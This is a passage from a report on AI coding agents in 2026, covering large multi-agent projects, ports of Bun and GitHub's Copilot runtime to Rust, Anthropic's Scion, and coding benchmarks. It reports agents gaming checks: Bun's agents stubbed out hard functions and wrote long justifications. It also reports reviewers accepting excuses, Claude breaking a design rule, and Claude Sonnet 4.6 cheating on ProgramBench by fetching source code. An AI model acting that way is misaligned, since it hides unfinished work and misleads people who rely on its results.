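| Opus 4.8 / Composer 2.5 | $411 | $928 | $1,339 |

The remaining cost, mostly planning, is similar in the two runs, so nearly all of the saving came from the workers. Lin's explanation is that only a few moments in a large job need a very capable model, and once a planner has written precise instructions, a cheaper model can follow them. The choice of planner still affects how much work the workers do. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus 4.8 as a planner because it used far fewer tokens, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's, and the whole run cost much more.

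Anthropic has reported similar savings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, a team with Fable 5 as planner and the smaller Sonnet 5 as workers reached 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone for 46% of the cost, though on a test of web research rather than coding. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 did the work and called Fable 5 for advice about once per task, which gave 92% of the performance for 63% of the cost.

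Passing one test suite doesn't show that AI has successfully rewritten SQLite, because a database must also survive power cuts and years of use. Quite a few people nonetheless took the news that way, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). *Cursor Agent Swarms* points out that Cursor was testing its own product, and that the finding about cheap workers favors Cursor's own model. It also objects that the approach relies on SQLite's excellent test suite, which most projects lack. The suite was used to measure the result, but the agents worked without it. They may still have had help from SQLite's public source code, which was probably in the models' training data.

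More importantly, Lin compared teams only with other teams, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a team does better than a single agent.

### A thousand agents

The largest teams so far belong to Anthropic, which described two of them in November 2026. In the first, one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days, or about 22 years of agent time if all of them worked throughout. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that the system starts on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers for disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. This shows that the parts exist and work well enough for a demonstration, but gives little evidence of how reliable they are or how much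 of the agents' work was wasted.

Anthropic has given much more detail about the second project, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in 129 pages. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting it, here in the programming language Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The result is a very large codebase, which the agents share through Git like any other.

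Anthropic did this twice. The first run began on August 7, according to Anthropic's timeline, and took 11 days. Dozens of agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and about 6 billion output tokens, and the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them what to do next. Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reported in September that the agents in those attempts started well but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026).

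Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed, solved the problem. It keeps a graph that links every statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent can look up which statements are ready to work on. It stores a plain-language description of each theorem to help agents find and reuse earlier results. It also keeps statements and proofs in separate files so that many agents can work without editing the same ones.

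*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, an attempt to do without both Prove2Me and the researcher. One lead agent and 999 helpers received a list of 60 statements, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Each agent had its own Git branch and its own virtual machine without internet access. In earlier tests, all the agents had shared one machine, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had exhausted its memory, disk space or processor time.

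All the agents could also use an empty Postgres database, which many agents can write to at once, so it avoids the waiting that had badly slowed Cursor's agents when they shared a file. Anthropic told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect tasks from it, and let the agents decide the rest. During the run, the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, with encouragement to keep going.

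A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes the run. Within ten minutes the lead had set up five tables in the database, for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After about 27 minutes the team had proved three statements. Helpers rated 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved nearly all the agents to the remaining ten, which they proved within about 70 minutes.

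The team then went back to the hard ones, and the helpers gradually began to create and claim subtasks without waiting for the lead. The last big obstacle was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing that part at less than 1%. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks in a tree up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the complete proof 18 minutes later.

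The second proof was one-seventh as long as the first and took about 2 billion output tokens, one-third as many. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 230 days just to write that much text, so a team is the only practical way to get a result soon on a job of this size.

The second team had at least ten times as many agents as the first and finished in about a ninth of the time, but the extra agents may not explain all of the speedup. The second team also used a newer model, and Anthropic started it off with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (small results used in larger proofs) that the first team had already proved. The list of 60 milestones also settled part of the plan in advance. Martin calls the run a toy experiment.

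Formal proofs are also close to ideal for teams of agents. A theorem's statement fixes exactly what other agents may rely on, and once Lean has accepted a proof, another agent can replace it with a shorter one without breaking anything built on it. The boundaries between parts of an ordinary program are rarely this clear. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's models, notes that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another, citing large software projects as an example.

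### One agent against a team at the same cost

None of these projects shows what a single agent would have done with the same money. Two studies from late 2026 come closer to answering that by testing the subagents built into ordinary products, where the main agent decides whether to start subagents and what to give them. These teams are much smaller than Cursor's or Anthropic's largest.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) compared a single Codex agent with one that could run up to 20 subagents at once. Both had to build whole programs from scratch. Thirty tasks came from NL2Repo, which describes a Python library in words, and thirty from ProgramBench, which also provides a working copy of the program that the agent can run but whose code it can't read. The score was the share of hidden tests that the program passed. The researchers saved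 and scored the code every five minutes, so they could compare the two setups at equal time or cost.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | One agent after $3 | With subagents after $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% for $3.02 | 70.6% for $11.56 | 67.1% | 31.5% |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% for $5.69 | 77.4% for $18.32 | 67.6% | 0% |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% for $1.77 | 71.0% for $5.52 | 67.9% | 39.9% |
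| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% for $5.50 | 84.2% for $14.30 | 76.0% | 1.0% |

Subagents raised the final score by one to five points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost they gave no advantage. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team outscored a single agent only after spending about four times the single agent's average. Teams scored zero at $3 because ProgramBench tests only the whole program and the main agent connects the parts relatively late, so nothing could run yet. Subagents usually didn't save much time either, and with GPT-6 Sol the team took longer than a single agent.

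Even the small gains are uncertain. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, and one task accounts for 2.5 points of the 4.7-point gain in the GPT-6.1 Sol comparison. The gain was generally larger on hard tasks, but the evidence is mixed on whether it shrinks as models improve. From the oldest of the three models to the newest, the average gain on 16 hard tasks fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that newer models need subagents less. But on the ten hard tasks in their random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points.

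The October study, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more products and kinds of task. The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, the coding agent of the Chinese company Moonshot, on 354 tasks with subagents switched on and off, for 2,124 runs in all. Both versions had the same model and time limit, but the runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. The extra tokens should have favored the teams, yet their overall success rates ranged from 2.3 percentage points higher to 11.9 points lower than without subagents, depending on the product.

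The result depended heavily on the size of the task. The table compares SWE-bench Verified, where a fix usually changes a few lines, with LoopsBench, which consists of long jobs.

| Tasks fully solved | SWE-bench Verified, one agent | SWE-bench Verified, subagents | LoopsBench, one agent | LoopsBench, subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 71% | 71% | 21% | 25% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 83% | 59% | 7% | 21% |
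| Kimi Code (Kimi K3) | 77% | 59% | 25% | 25% |

The losses on the short tasks are large, and a hundred tasks is enough to take them seriously. The gains on LoopsBench are less certain because the sample included only 28 of its jobs, and Claude Code improved by solving six of them instead of two. The share of tests passed, a finer measure, also improved for all three products on LoopsBench. Across the four benchmarks of long tasks, subagents helped more when there was more code to write. Parallel work didn't make the products faster on average, and runs with subagents took longer in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

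### Where the teams went wrong

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with subagents switched on and found coordination failures in 650 of them. Running out of time was a common failure. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for handling genetic data. After 17.5 minutes it gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and, assuming they had two hours, waited for all of them to finish. Time ran out before the main agent combined their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. In another run, 17 subagents studied how a program behaved but none of them wrote any code, so the result passed no tests.

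The researchers counted 804 failures. The two most common, using up the time limit on too many subagents and stopping subagents before they finished, made up 35% of the total. A longer limit would presumably have prevented some of these, so the study may understate what the teams could do with more time.

Another 26% came from agents writing to the same files at once. Subagents in these products often share one workspace, while Cursor's workers and Anthropic's thousand agents each had their own copy. Two of Claude Code's subagents kept deleting and recreating the same temporary folder, and one continued working with the other's files without noticing. Large projects had already found ways to prevent most of these conflicts, so they are a weakness of the products more than of agent teams in general.

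Dependencies between parts are a harder problem. Lyu and colleagues had a Codex team rebuild the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and delegated the nine standard libraries, one to each subagent. The team did worse than a single agent. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 needed access to the core's record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries depended on this access, but no agent had been assigned to provide it.

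The team's worst result came in longer runs on three hard tasks, where the researchers kept telling both setups to continue. On a compiler called solar, the team ended 20 points behind. Its main agent had added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, and every line that imports another file ends that way. The agent then ran 27 checks but missed the mistake because they all used one-line programs. This edit doesn't explain the whole gap, because two repeat runs also finished behind even though similar mistakes did them little harm. The team won on the same task with a different product and model, Claude Code and Opus 5.5.

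### Getting the benefits without the team

When subagents did help, a single agent could often get part of the same benefit more cheaply. On hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop as soon as its own few checks passed. On a database tool called atlas, it stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% after Lyu and colleagues added one sentence to its instructions, telling it to try out every part of the original program first and compare results at the end.

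Across all the hard tasks, that sentence raised the average score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. A few tasks like atlas account for most of this, and the median gain from the sentence was only 1.3 points. The sentence didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already works longer before it stops and passed 88% of the atlas tests by itself.

Subagents also start with an empty context window, as a single agent does when the harness restarts it. There was little earlier evidence for fresh sessions, and it covered jobs of about an hour. Lyu and colleagues tested restarts on code that an agent had already been working on for 8 to 12 hours. In one version they restarted the agent every three hours, and in the other they let it continue with compaction. The fresh sessions improved the program faster during the first hour in all six comparisons but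 ended clearly ahead in only one. In that comparison, the old session spent an hour on the single open problem in its notes, while a fresh one reexamined the whole program. New teams that started from the same code improved it sooner, but no more than the restarted single agent did for the same money.

Delta, a program that displays the differences between files, was the only task on which the team stayed clearly ahead at equal cost with both the oldest and the newest model. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put its 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. The researchers think the tidier structure helped, since restarting the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent didn't close the gap. They had also told the team to divide the program into modules, but the same instruction without subagents accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. Newer models divide their code more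 even when working alone. In the long runs, the median number of files that a single agent wrote rose from one with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 99 in the original programs.

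## 2026: rewriting and replacing large existing programs

Most of the projects described so far started from an empty folder. In 2026 developers also gave agents large programs that already worked, usually to translate them into another programming language. Software companies had long regarded such jobs as risky. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that Netscape had made the worst strategic mistake a software company can make by deciding to rewrite its code from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub among the companies that have recently taken on rewrites anyway.

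Spolsky argued that old code contains years of fixes for problems nobody remembers, and that a rewrite throws them away. Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, accepts this but argues that it doesn't apply to a port, which translates a program into another language and keeps its behavior. The old fixes survive in that behavior and in the tests. Danjou's team at Mergify has been porting a command-line tool from Python to Rust, one command at a time, although Danjou can't write Rust.

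### The old program as oracle

A port suits agents for two reasons. The old code specifies what each part should do, including details that a person writing instructions would leave out. The old program can also serve as an oracle, a source of correct answers for checking the new code automatically. Suppose a shop's old program charges $4.99 to ship a parcel and the new one charges $5.00. A script that sends the same orders to both will find the difference, even if nobody at the shop knows why the price is $4.99. Anthropic's agents used an existing compiler this way when they wrote a new one, but Cursor's agents had to rebuild SQLite without the original program.

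Kling (2026) applied the idea strictly when porting part of the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine to Rust, requiring the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port covered the code that reads a script and turns it into bytecode, the compact instructions that the engine then runs. It came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. Kling chose what to port and in what order, and steered Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts.

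This kind of oracle covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Engineer's Codex notes that agents tend to miss things the old system does that no document or test mentions.

### How Sumner ported Bun

Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Bun also exchanges data with a JavaScript engine that releases memory automatically, and mistakes where the two systems meet caused many of its crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. But Sumner expected that porting Bun to Rust by hand would take a small team a year, during which they couldn't add features or fix bugs, and had planned to keep using Zig. Sumner thought it was worth spending a week trying the port with the new Claude model, but didn't expect it to work. Sumner changed course after a few days, when most of the tests began to pass.

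Those tests made the port practical. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so they work the same way whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux there are about 60,000 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then went through every data structure in the program to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, which Rust often requires the programmer to state explicitly but Zig does not. Sumner wanted the result to look like a direct translation so that anyone who knew the old code could navigate the new code. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448.

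The full run went wrong within about two minutes. Many agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded everyone's uncommitted changes. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner settled on four copies with 16 agents in each, and banned every Git command except those that commit a specific file.

The agents worked in groups of four. One wrote the code, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the proposed change but none of the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library, but Rust freed the block before the library had finished with it. The code compiled and looked plausible but would have corrupted memory. A reviewer found the fault before the merge.

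At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. Sumner then moved them through a series of stages, each with its own errors to fix.

| Stage | Unit of work | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the code | one file | reviewing agents |
| Make it compile | one of about 100 packages | Rust's compiler |
| Make it start | one Bun command | crash reports |
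| Pass the tests on one machine | one test file | failing tests |
| Pass the tests everywhere | one platform | failing tests on six platforms |

The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents could divide among themselves. But when Sumner asked the agents to make every package compile, they began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

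In the first complete test run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. On May 14, 11 days after the start, the new version passed every test on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged more than a million new lines. During the port, Sumner had mostly watched the agents' output and compared parts of the old and new code. When a fault kept recurring, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

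### What broke afterwards

Users and developers later found 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers use assertions to stop a program if a condition that should always hold is false. Zig runs the code inside Bun's assertions in every version of the program, but the agents chose a type of assertion that Rust leaves out of the version for users, along with any code inside it. One assertion contained the call that registers a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in the developers' version but broke for some users.

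Elsewhere, the agents left a temporary value of 64 where the original had used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The 1.4 million checks had evidently not covered such cases.

The port still seems to have achieved its purpose. By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. In one test, a program that packaged the same small project 2,000 times used 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745. Some of these improvements came from later work that Rust made easier. About 4% of the code is still in sections where the compiler doesn't enforce all of Rust's memory rules, partly because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries.

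The 11 days therefore cover only the time taken to reach a version that passed its tests. On July 8, eight weeks after the merge, Bun 1.4 was still only a preview. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and set up constant testing of Bun's parsers with generated inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes. The $165,000 estimate excludes this work. Claude Code was already running on the preview, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy.

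### Replacing a reviewer with a comparison

A good explanation can persuade reviewing agents to accept bad code, a general weakness that Sumner's rule about long comments addressed. The same problem affected a 2026 project to decompile a shooter game, which means reconstructing readable source code from the finished program's machine code. At first a reviewing agent decided whether each piece was good enough, and it accepted plausible excuses for pieces that didn't match the original.

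The decision then depended on a byte-by-byte comparison. Software can compile a reconstructed function and compare the result with the original machine code, so an explanation can't excuse a mismatch. Cheaper models were then good enough for the work. This makes sense because a weak model can keep trying until it gets a match, and a failure only means another attempt. With a lenient reviewer, some of those failures would have ended up in the finished code.

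Most ports can't use such a strict check. Zig and Rust produce different machine code even for equivalent programs, so Sumner could compare only the behavior of the two versions of Bun. Kling could require byte-identical output because both versions of the Ladybird code generated the same kind of bytecode.

### GitHub's gradual port

GitHub was more cautious when it moved the harness behind its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust. The harness is the software that runs sessions, tools and model calls for Copilot's terminal agent and several code editors. The team wanted other programs to be able to load it directly, without a separate copy of Node.js, which runs TypeScript and JavaScript outside a browser. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the original account.

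Toub, a Microsoft engineer, ported the Copilot runtime to Rust one component at a time. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the job took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. A standard interface between Node.js and compiled code let the old and new parts run together, and GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port.

Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the two halves, and developers may never delete that code. But at GitHub, it let users run each new component soon after the agents wrote it, so a fault was likely to show up while only a little code had changed. The rest of the team could also keep adding features, as Toub says in a passage that Downie quotes in *Making the migration affordable* (2026). Developers can almost ignore changes to the old program during an 11-day port,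 but not during one that takes three and a half months.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. Their review can't have been very detailed, since the new code has more than 800,000 lines, an average of over 6,000 per pull request, and Jovanović notes that no person read all of it. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program and 6 to 21 times as fast when another program loaded it directly. Direct loading was still optional in October.

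### How much human time the agents saved

The agents' tokens cost about $120,000 at GitHub, close to the $165,000 for Bun, a program of similar size. Toub estimates that the port took about three weeks of his working time. The savings are harder to establish because nobody ported either program by hand for comparison.

| Port | Time with agents | Estimate without agents | Source of the estimate |
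|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 11 days | three engineers for about a year | Sumner |
| Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks | a whole team for a year or two | Toub |
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine (part) | 2 weeks | several months | Kling |

Each estimate comes from the person who directed the port. Sumner's employer, Anthropic, sells the model, and Toub's sells Copilot. Programmers can also misjudge time savings in good faith, as the developers in METR's first productivity trial did even after finishing their tasks. But only a very large error would erase the savings claimed here. Most of METR's expert estimates were within a factor of four, though for much shorter tasks. If Sumner's guess was four times too high, the port would still have taken one engineer nine months.

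A more basic problem is that neither company would have paid what the work cost before agents. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. So it is more accurate to say that agents made these ports affordable than that they saved Anthropic three years of an engineer's salary.

The figures for migrations inside a company's codebase, where the program stays in the same language but its parts work together differently, are equally striking but harder to interpret. Stripe completed one in a day in a codebase of 50 million lines, which at ten tokens a line would fill a million-token context window 500 times. But a migration changes only the places that use whatever is being replaced, so the size of the codebase is a poor measure of the work involved. At Salesforce, a migration of APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other, took 13 days and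 had been estimated at 231 person-days. If those 13 days are elapsed time, the saving depends on how many people were involved. One person would have used about an eighteenth of the estimated effort, while a team of six would have used 78 person-days, or about a third.

A Microsoft job advertisement described an even larger plan, to replace a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030 at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernize systems of several million lines in months. The rate no longer looks impossible, since Sumner ported more than half a million lines of Bun in 11 days. But Bun has an unusually thorough test suite that doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Van Deursen is worried about executives in government and finance, where old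 systems are a major problem, and an agent would have much less to check its work against in a system with few tests.

### Scion: replacing a program with a different design

Replacing a program is different work when the new one isn't modeled on the old, as with Scion, Anthropic's new source-control system. Anthropic kept most of its code in a single Git repository. The number of changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, mainly because Claude was writing so much code. Anthropic published its account of the replacement on October 13, and Second Thoughts quotes it at length.

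Git gives every user a complete repository that works offline, but nearly all the users at Anthropic were agents and automatic jobs that were always online. Automatic testing alone fetched the code about 25 million times a day. A compressed working copy is more than 25 gigabytes, so without shortcuts Git would have had to move over 600 million gigabytes a day. Anthropic had been handling the load with several hundred internal copies of the repository. A faithful port of Git would not have helped, because Git's design caused the problem.

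Scion keeps the history on central servers and sends each user only the files they read. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, Scion stores each change as a list of the altered files with pointers to their contents, so the servers can accept many changes at once without locking anything. Scion needs one two-hundredth of the processing power and memory of the internal copies it replaced, and testing jobs get their code in seconds instead of minutes.

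Seven people built Scion, along with a code review tool and about six related systems, and moved the whole company over in five months. They took ideas from similar systems at Google and Meta, and made the main design decisions themselves. All the engineers rated Claude as better than themselves at writing code, but they often had to tell it "no". It sometimes broke a central rule of the system to support a pattern that the system should never have allowed, and it built defenses against hypothetical problems. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) adds that Claude sometimes wrote slow, brute-force code for a job that existing tools could already do. A test suite inherited from Git wouldn't have caught most of these mistakes, because they concern Scion's design rather than whether its output is correct.

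The engineers still review every change, but they now examine its purpose instead of reading every line. To find errors in the code, the team had Claude build simulations and tests with randomly generated inputs. Where an old program existed, the work was much like the ports. The team had hand-written most of its software for importing code from Git, and when Claude Mythos Preview rewrote it, the new version ran four times as fast and used a twentieth of the memory.

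Anthropic also stopped relying on a single queue that locks the repository while it checks each change, because thousands of changes now arrive in parallel. It concentrates on tests that run after a merge and before deployment, and Claude resolves the conflicts. Lin had reached a similar compromise with Cursor's browser team.

Anthropic says a project like this would once have taken years and many more engineers. This estimate also comes from the people who did the work, but Second Thoughts offers an outside comparison with a similar project at Google, which took more than four years and a larger team. The Google team faced harder problems but didn't build code review or search tools. Scion also relies on established storage services such as Google's Spanner database, which makes recovery much easier if a bug corrupts the data.

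Few organizations could repeat the project in the same way. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic spends far more on tokens for its internal development than other companies could afford. Scion also depends on Anthropic's own tools for code review and testing, and the company doesn't plan to sell it. But Anthropic expects others to reach Git's limits within 6 to 12 months. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) describes a competing approach that keeps Git's protocol and changes the servers behind it, so customers wouldn't have to replace their other tools.

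## 2026: tests of building whole programs and extending them

Companies chose which of their rewrites to describe, so the projects at Bun, GitHub and Anthropic don't show how often agents succeed at work of that size. Benchmarks measure success rates better because they give many agents the same jobs and count the failures. But SWE-bench and its closest successors mostly test small repairs. Even in SWE-bench Pro, the typical human fix is only about 107 lines, according to *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

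Such tests leave out much of software development. The project already has a structure, a programming language and a build system, so the agent chooses none of them. The test also ends with the first patch, so the agent never has to extend a program it designed badly. Newer benchmarks cover these parts, and the agent may start from a written description, a working copy of a program, an older release, or its own code from an earlier step.

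### Building from a written description

In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the agent starts with an empty folder and builds a Python library from a description of about 18,800 tokens. Annotators wrote 104 of these descriptions by working backwards from real projects. Each one describes every function that the tests will call and gives the expected folder structure, which leaves the agent fewer design decisions. The score is the average share of the original project's tests that the new library passes.

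In December 2025 the best agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 40% and rarely completed a whole library. In a November 2026 comparison in *From Repositories to Training Environments*, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11 points higher in the subagent study, which used 30 of the tasks, so scores from different setups are not directly comparable.

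*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter test, with 17 tasks in six languages. The agent receives a product description and an "interface contract", which fixes the names and arguments that the tests will use. One task is to write a parser for TOML, a format for settings files. The parser must let users supply their own way of converting decimal numbers. A hidden test supplies an exact decimal type and checks that 0.1 is read without the tiny rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

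The agent has two hours and can't see the tests or reach code-hosting sites. It must deliver a project that is ready to run, because the judging software doesn't install or repair anything. It gets no credit if any test fails. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of the 17 tasks for a total of $81. Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness solved 14 for $196. No configuration solved the hardest task, a navigation filter written in C.

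Each of these models solved three fewer tasks in another harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 in Claude Code. Each configuration ran only once per task, so luck may explain part of the difference. The researchers picked the first 11 projects because they are well known and the models have very likely seen their code. The researchers expect lower scores on unfamiliar projects.

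### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

Other tests let the agent check its work against the original program. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent must write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. The 200 originals range from tools of a few hundred lines to FFmpeg, a large package for processing video and sound. The median has 8,635 lines.

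An agent also wrote the hidden tests. It ran each original program on many inputs, recorded the results, and kept adding tests to reach code that earlier ones had missed. The median program has 770 tests. The agents being tested have no internet access. When a side experiment allowed it, a panel of language models judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the source code.

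None of the nine models in the original evaluation, published on May 6, 2026, fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Six days later, Lieret (2026) reported the first full solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 solved one task twice, once in C and once in Python, using a different setting for reasoning length each time. By November, GPT-6.1 Sol was passing an average of about 80% of the hidden tests in the subagent study.

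MirrorCode is a similar benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in June. The agent can run a program but not read its code, and must rebuild it so that the output matches exactly. The agent also gets example tests and a tool it can use at any time to score its code against them. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. A task counts as solved only if all tests pass.

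The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led the first MirrorCode results with 56%, while every model failed on the most complex programs. A month earlier, Opus 4.7 had not solved a single ProgramBench task. The two benchmarks use different programs, but the model also did less work on ProgramBench. It stopped there after an average of 93 calls, at a cost of $3.81, although the limits were 1,000 steps and six hours. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a run in which Opus 4.7 worked for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, to rebuild gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks.

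The visible tests probably explain much of that persistence. An agent that sees a list of failures has a reason to continue, while an agent on ProgramBench has to think of inputs that might reveal a difference. Neither benchmark tests this explanation directly. MirrorCode's current leaderboard can't be compared with the 56%, because it leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI says MirrorCode is still not fully solved.

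The original programs in both benchmarks are mostly open-source, so models may remember some of the code. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs for which it had found no sign of memorization, and failed on others that a model seemed to remember. This suggests that most results did not depend on memorization. Yang, Lieret and colleagues made the models use a different programming language from the original, which makes copying from memory harder. Two Claude Opus models then scored lower, but all three GPT models scored higher.

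### Adding the next release

Most developers extend programs that already exist. Xu and colleagues built a test from 115 version upgrades of 17 open-source projects in five languages. The agent starts with the old release and a "roadmap" that describes the new features, typically as five separate targets. The roadmap specifies details such as default values and error behavior but not how to write the code. The agent has two hours for each upgrade, and the median upgrade changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files.

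In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed every target in 39.1% of the upgrades, Claude Opus 4.6 in 32.2%, and GPT-5.4 in 29.6%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do at the end of the year. The differences between kinds of work are more useful. On average, the models passed 64% of the targets that fixed a bug but only 36% of those that required a new component, so a test consisting only of bug fixes overstates how well an agent would handle a whole release.

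### Single jobs that would take people weeks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks that the researchers estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to port Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on many servers, from Go to Rust. Others include building a copy of the chat service Slack and fine-tuning a small language model. Agents get two to ten hours, depending on the task. Hidden tests check the results, and for most of the product copies another agent also operates the user interface.

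Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task. In June 2026, no combination succeeded in as many as 30% of its runs, though the models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The 1,300 runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens each, but the median was 7.6 million and the longest run used 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens, and most of the rest was earlier history sent to the models again.

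Longer runs were not more successful. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. In one harness, Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored runs that compacted their history passed, while 8.9% of those without compaction did. Compaction may not have caused the failures, since an agent in trouble keeps working and is more likely to fill its context window. Some agents clearly got stuck, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

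### Building on one's own code

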